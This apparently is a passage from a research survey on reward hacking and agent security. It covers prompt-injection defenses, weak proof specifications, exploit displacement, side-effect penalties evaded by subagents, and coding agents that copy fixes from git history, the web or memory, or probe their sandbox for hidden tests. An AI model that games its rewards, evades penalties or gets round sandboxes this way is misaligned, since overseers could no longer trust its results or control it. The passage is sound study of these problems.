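On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with individually protected agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark overstated the safety of individually protected agents, because an attack designed for their weakness worked. Multi-CaMeL reduced agents' task success, but only modestly for the most capable models.

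### Rules for whole plans and labels for data

CaMeL checks one tool call at a time against its security rules. This can't enforce a rule like the one Nikolaou and colleagues describe, which requires an agent that handles security alerts to resolve or escalate each incident ticket before it finishes. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine and searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, it describes the violation to the privileged model, which repairs the plan.

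This repair step selects for plans that pass the check, and those plans may not serve the user. CaMeLoT labels any value that the privileged model writes directly into the plan as trusted. So if a rule rejects Bob's address because it came from the chat channel, a plan with a guessed address would pass. An agent could also satisfy the ticket rule by marking a ticket as resolved without fixing anything.

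*SPA* (2026) describes FIDES, a system that labels everything the planning model has read by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. If the model reads a private file and an unknown web page, its context becomes both confidential and untrusted. FIDES can then stop the model from sending public messages or taking actions that require trusted information. Rules written separately for each tool can express finer distinctions, but *SPA* warns that the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete.

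The strictest guarantee is noninterference, which means changing secret data has no effect on what an unauthorized reader sees. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a version of it for every program in a small language for building agents, including CaMeL-style agents. The guarantee concerns probabilities, because language models are random, and it doesn't cover information leaked by whether a program finishes.

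Noninterference is too strict for data that pass through a language model, according to *GIF* (2026), because any word may slightly influence any later one. *GIF* instead measures how much information flows from an input to an output, so that designers can intervene when the flow is large. An agent could learn to use all the flow allowed below the threshold for intervention.

These systems control which data can influence a tool call, but they don't establish that the call serves the user's purpose. The agent that upgraded an airline ticket to change the flights used permitted calls on the customer's own booking, so a data-flow check would not have stopped it. CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from the user's request, such as an action the plan must include. This catches a plan that omits the action but not one that performs it badly.

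### Specification, proof and trusted base

A machine-checked proof starts with a specification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) define a specification as the properties a program must have, together with assumptions about its environment, such as how the network behaves. The proof shows that the program has those properties if the assumptions hold, and a proof checker confirms every step.

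The trusted base is everything that the guarantee depends on but the proof doesn't verify. It includes the specification, the checker and other verification tools, the operating system and the hardware.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense. The checker is small, which makes it very hard to fool. A model rewarded for accepted proofs therefore has little chance of faking one, but it could still earn the reward by proving an easier statement than the one its designers intended.

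Suppose designers want a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and they specify only that the output must be in order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j.

A routine that always returns an empty list meets a specification that only requires the output to be in order, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is trivial and valid. If the designers also require the output to be as long as the input, the routine can turn [3, 1, 3] into [0, 0, 0]. If they add that every number in the output must appear in the input, it can return [1, 1, 1].

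To close the gap, they have to require that each number appears as often in the output as in the input:

count(x, out) = count(x, in) for every x.

Together with the ordering condition, this leaves only one correct output for each input, here [1, 3, 3]. The two conditions still don't limit how long the routine can run. If the designers use similar conditions to sort payments by date, those conditions also don't determine the order of two payments made on the same day.

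### Bugs in verified systems

Sorting is easy to specify compared with most software. Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed if it didn't |
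| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification didn't require the server to ignore duplicate requests |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. Proof evidently worked well for the parts it covered. The bugs were in the trusted base, mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the interface between verified and unverified parts.

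The specification bugs had not yet caused any errors. For example, IronFleet's server ignored duplicate requests, although its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. A server that counts visits could then count the same visit twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property.

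The other specification bug was in a Chapar example where one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. A check should have confirmed that anyone who could see the message could also see the photo, but it only confirmed that the message wasn't empty. The program had already established that, so the check could never fail.

In IronFleet, programmers included the function missing from the specification because they knew servers need it. A learner rewarded only for passing verification would have no reason to include it and might leave it out if that made the proof easier. To find such gaps, Fonseca and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking the program. If the broken version still passes verification, the specification probably omits something. Their study covers only three research prototypes, so it can't show how common each kind of bug is in general.

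### When AI models write the proofs

In some recent projects, people write the specifications and AI models write the proofs, which prevents the models from replacing the intended statement with an easier one. For *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026), the researchers wrote all the definitions, theorem statements and proof outlines, and used AI tools to fill in the detailed steps of a paper proof of about 100 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took about two weeks to produce the machine-checked version. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) also kept control of the specifications while agents built proofs about a data compression library.

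That protection disappears if the model also writes the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's code libraries into formal models, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real but argue that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

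Tolmach and Klaus work for a formal verification company, and they don't measure how often models prove a statement that is too weak. The nearest evidence comes from tests rather than proofs. For example, Bercovich and colleagues' dataset includes programs that passed their tests without implementing any real logic.

A specification can also differ slightly from the thing it describes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a model write an interpreter for part of Python and prove that the interpreter followed a formal account of Python's behavior. In tests on more than 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter's results matched those of CPython, the standard interpreter, in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases that the proof alone could not have revealed.

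### How a real guarantee states its bounds

The Python interpreter was part of a larger project described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that, for 239 specified entry points, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

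The proofs assume that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and that the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system behave as modeled. OpenNET notes that the proofs don't cover problems with multithreading, code that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware.

Within those bounds, the guarantee is much stronger than a test result because it covers every permitted input. But a decompression program that returned the wrong file without crashing would still satisfy it. Anthropic went further for zlib, a widely used compression method, and used a model to prove that the Linux kernel's version follows the format's published standard.

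The no-crash specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to look for crashes. Claude didn't have to decide what to prove, but the guarantee covers only the code those tests run. Claude sometimes fixed bugs before proving anything. A "fix" that made a library reject every input would also prevent crashes, just as the empty list satisfies the ordering condition. Someone therefore has to check separately that the library still works as intended after each fix.

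Anthropic proved properties of the compiled programs, not of their source code. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that this shrinks the trusted base, because the guarantee no longer depends on a bug-free compiler. Leip's team has proved how a complete program behaves on x86, a more widely used type of processor that is harder to model.

### Can proofs cover the physical world?

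Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. They argue that testing is not enough, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release but users got around its safeguards within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better understanding of engineering theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, physicist Max Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans the sale of drugs without them.

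Critics doubt that proofs can cover the physical world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the landing software but had no proof that the rover would land safely. The essay cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

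*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proving a given DNA sequence can't harm people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. One reader objected that this misrepresents the proposals, some of which are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.

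Another critic, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. Both sides therefore agree that proofs about programs are useful, but they disagree about whether anyone can build a world model good enough to support a strong guarantee about physical events. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the model to include all potential effects relevant to the safety specification. The model doesn't have to be exact, because designers can deliberately overestimate the possible effects where feasible.

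This is realistic for a simple machine, since the cart's designers need only a lower limit on its braking power. But nobody knows a useful limit on how people might react to a message, and a model that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out nearly every message. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but Anthropic's results concern programs running on a processor whose instructions people had already defined precisely, so they are little evidence that anyone can model human bodies or societies equally well.

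Narrow guarantees need much less modeling, but they depend heavily on the specification. A DNA synthesizer that provably refuses every sequence on a list could still make a dangerous one that isn't on it.

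## When should blocking one exploit be expected to produce another?

Suppose an agent can earn its proxy reward in three ways. Exploit A scores 95, exploit B scores 80 and honest work scores 60. A fully trained agent will use A. If the designers block only A, the agent will switch to B. If they block A and also deduct 25 points for using B, B will score only 55, and the agent will do the honest work.

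More generally, let H be the proxy reward for honest work, and let exploit i score sᵢ and cost the agent cᵢ. Gaming ends when

H > sᵢ − cᵢ for every remaining exploit i that the learner can find.

Blocking an exploit removes only one option from this comparison. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), for example, after researchers blocked two kinds of exploit, gaming concentrated on the one kind that still earned reward.

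Designers can also change the scores. If they block A and award 81 points for honest work, the agent has no reason to use B, which earns 80. Alternatively, they can check for every kind of exploit and cancel the reward when they find one. If the check catches any exploit with probability p, A earns 95(1 − p) points on average, which is less than the original 60 points for honest work once p exceeds about 37%. A check that recognizes only A would push the agent to B once it caught more than about 16% of A's uses.

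Blocking A may also end the gaming if the learner is too weak to find B. A hard task lowers H, and if honest work earns the agent only 10 points, B is still the better choice even after a 60-point deduction. If the designers block A only after training, the agent can turn only to exploits it has already learned or can work out during a run. Quantilizers and KL limits can also keep the agent from using the highest-scoring exploit.

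### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that the next exploit will often be very similar to the blocked one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Each time the programmers penalize its plan, it makes the smallest change that avoids the penalty. When they penalize heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it looks for a new one that isn't on the list. When they penalize drugging people by force, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade them to take heroin voluntarily.

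The exploits available to an agent might score 95, 94.9, 94.8 and so on. Blocking the first lowers the agent's best available score by only 0.1 points, so designers have to block all of these exploits before honest work can be the highest-scoring option.

The argument applies only if the agent searches for ways to reach a goal, because then whatever made the first plan attractive also makes similar plans attractive. The domain must also be too rich for designers to list all the similar plans. In tic-tac-toe, they could forbid the center square and check that no other square works the same way. Finally, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Nobody can list all the winning moves in chess, but the rules define exactly which final positions count as wins, so designers can program in that definition instead of adding patch after patch.

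Arbital offers little evidence beyond the observation that people often respond to a new law by doing something that barely complies. It recommends restricting AI systems to approved kinds of plans instead of allowing everything that isn't explicitly forbidden. Tool allowlists follow this advice, but agents can still combine approved tools in unapproved ways.

In the discussion below the article, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, largely accepted the argument but questioned its importance. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes a goal minus a few improvised penalties, because that design seemed doomed for many reasons. Yudkowsky replied that systems designed to seek human approval would probably end up maximizing something too.

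Recent agents have responded in different ways when developers patched flawed rules. GLM-5.2 was instructed not to read a folder and ran a file from it, behaving much as Yudkowsky predicted. But the airline agent stopped using the upgrade loophole once the policy stated its purpose. Stating a policy's purpose can also cover exploits the designers never thought of.

### Measuring more of the task

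An agent can also respond to a patch by neglecting something else. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this with a theory that economists developed for employees whose pay depends on only part of their work. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the designers measure only some of them. If an aspect has true importance w and the designers reward it at rate r, the agent gives it the weight

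λr + (1 − λ)w if they measure it, and (1 − λ)w if they don't.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation, rather than the designers' real goal, drives the agent's behavior. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured aspect, and that overall quality is below the best possible.

Suppose a coding agent's work has three equally important aspects: correctness, readability and security. Let λ be 0.5, let w and r be 1, and let quality in each aspect equal the square root of the agent's effort on it. The best division of effort is then proportional to the square of each weight:

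| What designers measure | Correctness | Readability | Security | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67% | 17% | 17% | 1.63 |
| Correctness and readability | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1.67 |
| All three | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.73 |

Measuring readability improves the work overall but cuts the effort on security by a third. The patch is worthwhile unless security matters more than the designers assumed.

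Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows with the number of tools, because tools can interact in pairs and each interaction may need its own check. If a tenth of pairs interact, designers have at least 14.5 things to check on average with 10 tools, and 595 with 100. One check per tool would then cover at most 69% of them with 10 tools and at most 17% with 100. This conclusion assumes that evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, and that each interaction adds a separate aspect of quality. However, a single test of the final result might cover many interactions at once.

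The model describes neglect, which is different from tampering with a test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, warns against combining these behaviors into a single rate.

### When a smaller policy class can help

If blocking always led to another exploit, restrictions would be pointless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that limiting the available policies can help in principle. Let J(π) be a policy's expected true reward and P(π) its expected proxy reward. The proxy is hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

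P(π′) > P(π) but J(π′) < J(π).

A proxy reward is hackable if there is a pair of policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values all three equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable among the robot's eight possible cleaning plans, because a plan with a higher proxy score never cleans fewer rooms.

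Removing policies can eliminate these reversed pairs but can't create new ones. Suppose the designers require the robot to clean the attic first, then the bedroom, then the kitchen, and let it stop at any point. Even the proxy that counts only the attic is now unhackable, meaning it never rewards a change for the worse. But an unhackable proxy may still fail to reward good work. Here, the robot earns nothing more after the attic, so it may leave the other rooms dirty.

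The conditions for an unhackable proxy are much stricter if the agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning it can choose actions with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy must then either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same holds if designers consider only policies that are close to the best or close to deterministic. In all these cases, a proxy that usefully simplifies the true reward is therefore hackable.

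For any finite set of policies, there is provably an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof constructs one by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that scores some policies equally even though their true rewards differ, but never reverses the order of any two.

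Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found that this theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. If they all lie on one line, as they always do with only two policies, every proxy either ranks the policies correctly, reverses the whole ranking or scores them all equally, so no partial simplification is possible. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider the correction minor because designers can easily meet the condition in practice.

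The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but the designers' own proxy may not be suitable. Guarantees about particular proxies can be narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one according to the proxy and a trusted reference policy. The proxy therefore can't rank its own best policy above the reference if that policy is truly worse, but the guarantee doesn't cover any other pair of policies.

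A proxy that is unhackable among a finite set of policies can become hackable if the agent can randomize among them. This is an inference from the theorems, not a result that Skalse and colleagues state for finite sets. In the earlier example, the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom. A robot that cleans only the attic every day earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on a random 90% of days earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The proxy now favors the robot that does less, although it was unhackable among the eight fixed plans.

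If the agent can mix all the policies in any proportions, an unhackable proxy must again be constant or rank every mixture exactly as the true reward does, though more limited mixing can be harmless. Permitting only a few actions doesn't restrict the agent to a finite set of policies, because many learning algorithms choose actions at random.

These results show when gaming is possible but don't predict when it will happen. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts reversed pairs that a learner would probably never encounter. For example, a dishwashing robot could in theory earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward by solving climate change.

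The definition also treats tiny reversals like large ones. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for simulators, then show that the reversals are limited in size. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 0.01 percentage points. Over an effective horizon of 10 steps, one policy can't score more than 0.01 points better than another in the simulator and more than 0.01 points worse in reality. Over 100 steps, the limit is 1 point.

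### Penalties for side effects

Designers can avoid listing forbidden outcomes by penalizing any change to the agent's surroundings. At each step the agent then earns

r − β × d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that the choice of baseline can give the agent new reasons to misbehave.

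If a penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people cause. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal without touching the sushi, but two of the three penalties tested led it to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible.

A second option is to compare the actual state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent then has no reason to stop the customer from eating, but it may undo its own good work. In another simulation, a vase is moving toward the end of a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for the intact vase as a side effect. It can collect the reward and then put the vase back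 on the belt to break, which ends the penalty.

Suppose the penalty is 1 point for every step in which the actual state differs from the baseline. If the agent saves the vase with 18 steps left, it keeps 32 points. If it puts the vase back and the difference disappears after 4 steps, it keeps 46.

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in this simulation and found that many penalties with this baseline led to a broken vase. Agents without a penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so the safety measure caused the harmful behavior.

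Their repair, a stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt, and it gains nothing by putting the vase back. With this baseline, the agent avoided breaking the vase under every penalty they tested. To catch delayed damage, they also predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. An agent that puts a safe vase on a belt is therefore penalized for the breakage before it happens.

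Penalizing the agent in advance for predicted effects leaves another gap. Krakovna points out in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) that the agent then has no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion. Suppose an agent driving a car accelerates toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. It incurs the penalty for the predicted collision as soon as it accelerates. The collision is then the default outcome, so braking doesn't reduce that penalty and may add a new one.

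She suggests returning to the earlier baseline, in which the agent does nothing from the start, and changing the task reward. If the agent earns points for every step the vase is intact, it loses them by putting the vase back. In the example above, 3 points per step would outweigh the 1-point penalty. If designers can't change the reward, they can restart the comparison each time the agent completes part of its task. Both repairs depend on the reward reflecting which effects the designers want to keep.

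### Building a second agent

An agent may also avoid a penalty by having something else act for it. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* with a penalty designed to stop an agent from gaining power. The penalty measures changes in how quickly the agent could reach a red button, as a stand-in for its power in general.

With the stepwise baseline, the penalty is zero when the agent does nothing. The agent can therefore build a second robot, called a subagent, and then stand still forever while the subagent does the work. To avoid a penalty during construction, the agent must also keep its measured power unchanged. In Armstrong's solution, the agent programs the subagent to wait for two turns and then act freely. The agent could still walk to the button as quickly as before while building the subagent, so it never incurs a penalty.

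Designers can try to catch this by predicting the agent's power several steps ahead, assuming that the agent follows some standard policy. But the subagent can preserve the agent's measured power while the agent follows that policy, and act freely once the agent does something else. If the standard policy is to do nothing, the subagent can't distinguish the predicted case from the real one, because the agent does nothing in both, so it must keep preserving the agent's measured power.

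Comparing the actual state with a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start leaves a smaller gap. In Armstrong's example, the agent can reach its goal in 28 turns by a route that avoids the penalty, while a subagent can take a direct route in 9. The agent therefore benefits from building the subagent if doing so takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty. This works only if the agent gives up control, because if it could still order the subagent to press the button, the subagent's position would count toward the agent's own power.

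Some penalties are harder to evade. With this baseline, a penalty for losing power still constrains the agent, because the agent can't give its legs to an independent subagent without losing the ability to reach the button.

Counting the subagent's power in the penalty would require defining a subagent, which is hard. Armstrong notes that a boulder rolling in the right direction could do the same job. Another proposal is to design the penalty so that it always applies to creating a subagent. Armstrong objected in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this penalty must also exceed what the agent would incur without a subagent. Otherwise the agent will accept one penalty to avoid all later ones, just as exploit B is still worth using if it loses the agent 15 points instead of 25.

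Armstrong argues more generally that a penalty based on what an agent could do gives the agent a reason to restrict itself. If it disables its own ability to turn toward the red button, it can walk past the button without appearing to gain power.

He worked out the subagent's program himself, and a learner might never discover anything so elaborate. But software agents that can start other agents have simpler options. For example, a spending cap on each agent does little to limit total spending if an agent can start another with its own cap.

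### Measuring displacement

To find out how much gaming a block removes, designers can count runs before and after it. Displacement is the rise in other exploits divided by the fall in the blocked one:

displacement = (O₁ − O₀) / (A₀ − A₁),

where A is the number of runs with the blocked exploit, O is the number with any other exploit, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after.

In an invented example, blocking exploit A reduces it from 40 runs in 100 to none, while other exploits rise from 5 runs to 25. Displacement is the rise in other exploits divided by the fall in A, so here it is 20/40 = 0.5, and total gaming falls from 45 runs to 25. A displacement of 1 would mean the block hadn't reduced total gaming, and a value above 1 would mean gaming had increased. A negative value would mean the block had also reduced other exploits.

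Some displacement would occur even if the agent learned nothing new. Before the block, the agent used other exploits in 5 of the 60 runs in which it didn't use A. If it used them at the same rate in the 40 runs where it had used A, they would appear in about 3 of those runs, a displacement of 0.08. A value of 0.5 suggests that the agent found new exploits or turned to familiar ones because they suited the same tasks.

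Undetected exploits usually make measured displacement too low. Designers tend to build detectors from exploits they have already seen, and a block encourages the agent to use unfamiliar ones. If 10 more runs after the block involve an exploit that nobody recognizes, displacement is really 30/40 = 0.75, although the designers still measure 0.5. If some runs use a disguised version of A, the real fall in A is also smaller than it looks. (Exploits that go undetected equally often before and after the block don't affect the result.)

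Measured displacement also varies by chance. With 100 independent runs before the block and 100 after, a measured value of 0.5 is consistent with true values from about 0.25 to 0.75. If training continues after the block, designers need to train a copy of the agent for the same time without the block, because other exploits might have become more common anyway.

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of gaming state the number of independent runs, what counted as an exploit, whether the agent could see the tests, and whether the behavior continued after researchers closed the loophole. Reports of displacement should also list the new exploits separately, since 25 runs that delete a customer's data may be worse than 45 that skip a test.

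## What has happened when exploits were blocked in practice?

The best-documented case involves coding agents that copy a published bug fix instead of working out their own. Developers often train and test coding agents on real bugs from open-source projects. They restore a project's code to its state just before someone fixed the bug and give the agent a description of the problem. They then run tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone, and the agent earns its reward if the tests pass. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, and several of its variants work this way.

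Someone has already fixed the bug, so the answer may be in the project's stored history, on the web, in a newer release of the software or in what the model remembers from its training data. As with the Cybench puzzles, copying the answer defeats the purpose of the task, because agents will also have to repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Several teams have blocked some of these sources and recorded what the agents did next.

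### From the project's history to the web

Most projects use Git, a program that keeps every saved version of their code. Developers who build a task usually copy the whole history and then return the code to an earlier version, which can leave later versions, including the fix, in the copy. In 2025, users of SWE-bench reported that agents were reading those later versions (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*).

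The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba knew of this leak when it trained a coding model in early 2026. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team removed the links and labels that lead to later versions. But in the later stages of training, agents found many new ways to get the fix over the network. Some reconnected the project to its public copy on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and others downloaded the project's history from there.

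The team kept network access because agents also use it to install software and read documentation, but it blocked any command that contained both a link to the project's repository and the name of a program that accesses the network. An agent that tried such a command received a message explaining what was prohibited. Team members read the agents' runs and concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated the gaming. During training with this rule, the average run grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks.

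Reading runs by hand can show only that the inspectors recognized no gaming. The rule also relies on the wording of a command, so it would miss a download that doesn't name the repository. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its own models, describes an agent that installed a newer release of the software it was supposed to repair and read the fix there. The Qwen team did not publish counts for each route before and after the rule, so readers can't calculate how much gaming shifted to other routes.

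Leaks like these can influence training far more than their frequency of use suggests, because training reinforces rewarded attempts. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one early training run, agents used leaked reference code in 12% of their attempts at a set of programming tasks, but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering, but they don't report what agents tried afterward.

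### Sealing the history and the network

Cursor, a company that sells AI coding software, measured how much agents' scores depend on these routes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor sealed two benchmarks by deleting the project's history before each run and blocking all network access except downloads from approved package sites.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when exploits were blocked. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor has a commercial interest in how people compare these models and uses the result to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as its own, although Composer 2.5 had the largest drop.

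The small drop for Opus 4.6 helps rule out another explanation. Sealing the environment also removes legitimate help, such as online documentation, and this could lower scores without any gaming. If these tasks required that help, Opus 4.6 should have lost more than a point. (Newer models might still make better use of documentation.)

An AI auditor also read 731 open runs by Opus 4.8 without seeing which had passed. The auditor found that the model had looked up the fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the project's history in 9%. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of successful runs, or about 55 percentage points of its 87.1% score. If Opus 4.8 had been unable to pass any of those tasks without the fix, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It dropped only to 73.0%, so the model apparently still passed about three-quarters of them.

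It may have solved them itself or used a route that remained open, such as its memory or a newer release from an approved package site. Jain doesn't report an audit of the sealed runs, so the result shows how much the score depended on the closed routes, but not how much gaming was left.

The drop also varied with the model and its settings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at the maximum reasoning setting and 4.0 at the medium one. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points, so newer models do not always depend more on published fixes. Jain adds that attempts became more common when the instructions told a model to work without stopping.

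### What replaces the web

A lower score doesn't show what agents do instead of the blocked exploit. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) counted several kinds of shortcut with the network open and closed. They removed later fixes from the repository history, then ran three open models three times on each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual. Three AI judges read every run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted a shortcut and whether it had worked.

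With ordinary instructions, closing the network barely changed how often agents attempted a shortcut. It did change which shortcuts worked. The table shows percentages of runs, with the network open and then closed:

| Model | Any attempt | Any success | Success through the web | Success through memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7 → 58.7 | 43.8 → 25.2 | 28.4 → 0 | 16.0 → 25.2 |
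| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7 → 83.3 | 71.2 → 23.9 | 60.4 → 0 | 13.1 → 23.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1 → 91.0 | 79.2 → 34.0 | 63.7 → 0 | 20.7 → 33.9 |

"Memory" here means that the agent wrote code it claimed to remember from the real project. Agents also searched the local history more often once the network was closed. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried this in 39% of runs, up from 20%, but no attempt succeeded, because the researchers had cleaned the history.

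Closing the network shifted some of the gaming from the web to memory, but eliminated much more. For every 10 successes through the web that disappeared, successes through memory rose by about two or three.

The memory figures are uncertain, because it is hard to tell whether an agent is recalling a fix or inventing one. Two of the researchers checked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's runs on 100 tasks. In the runs with ordinary instructions and no network, they found 24 successful shortcuts and the AI judges found 30, but only 12 were found by both. There is also disagreement about whether recall is gaming. Gui treats it as honest work, because the model already has the knowledge when the run begins.

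In one case, the judges found more successful gaming after the network was closed. On DeepSWE, a set of newly written programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of successful shortcuts rose from 17.4% to 24.0%, entirely through memory. But the judges disagreed on a quarter of those runs, and the share of runs that passed the tests with help from a shortcut stayed at 7.7%.

### Searching a sealed environment

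Gui looked more closely at attempts that cannot succeed. He gave 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system, to eight models and, for comparison, Claude Opus 4.8. Agents could read the code and propose a solution but couldn't change anything. Gui had removed later versions from the history and blocked the network.

Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. Gui sorts the attempts into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, agents checked the project's normal history or the web for later versions. At the middle level, they searched Git's raw storage for deleted versions. At the highest, they searched the rest of the computer for newer copies of the code or for hidden tests, or examined the limits of the sandbox.

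One DeepSeek model had to fix a timing bug in Linux. It reasoned that it was probably working on a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the files. It searched the history, Git's storage, the network and the disk, found nothing, and returned to the task. A GLM model recalled that the real project had published a fix and tried to download it. When the download failed, it worked out its own fix.

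Models differed widely. On the ten tasks that didn't come from Linux, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made such attempts on nine, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so on only one. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on one task out of all 20. That task involved a build system failure, and Gui considers searching the installed packages a normal part of repairing such a failure. No model made such an attempt on two of the easier tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label.

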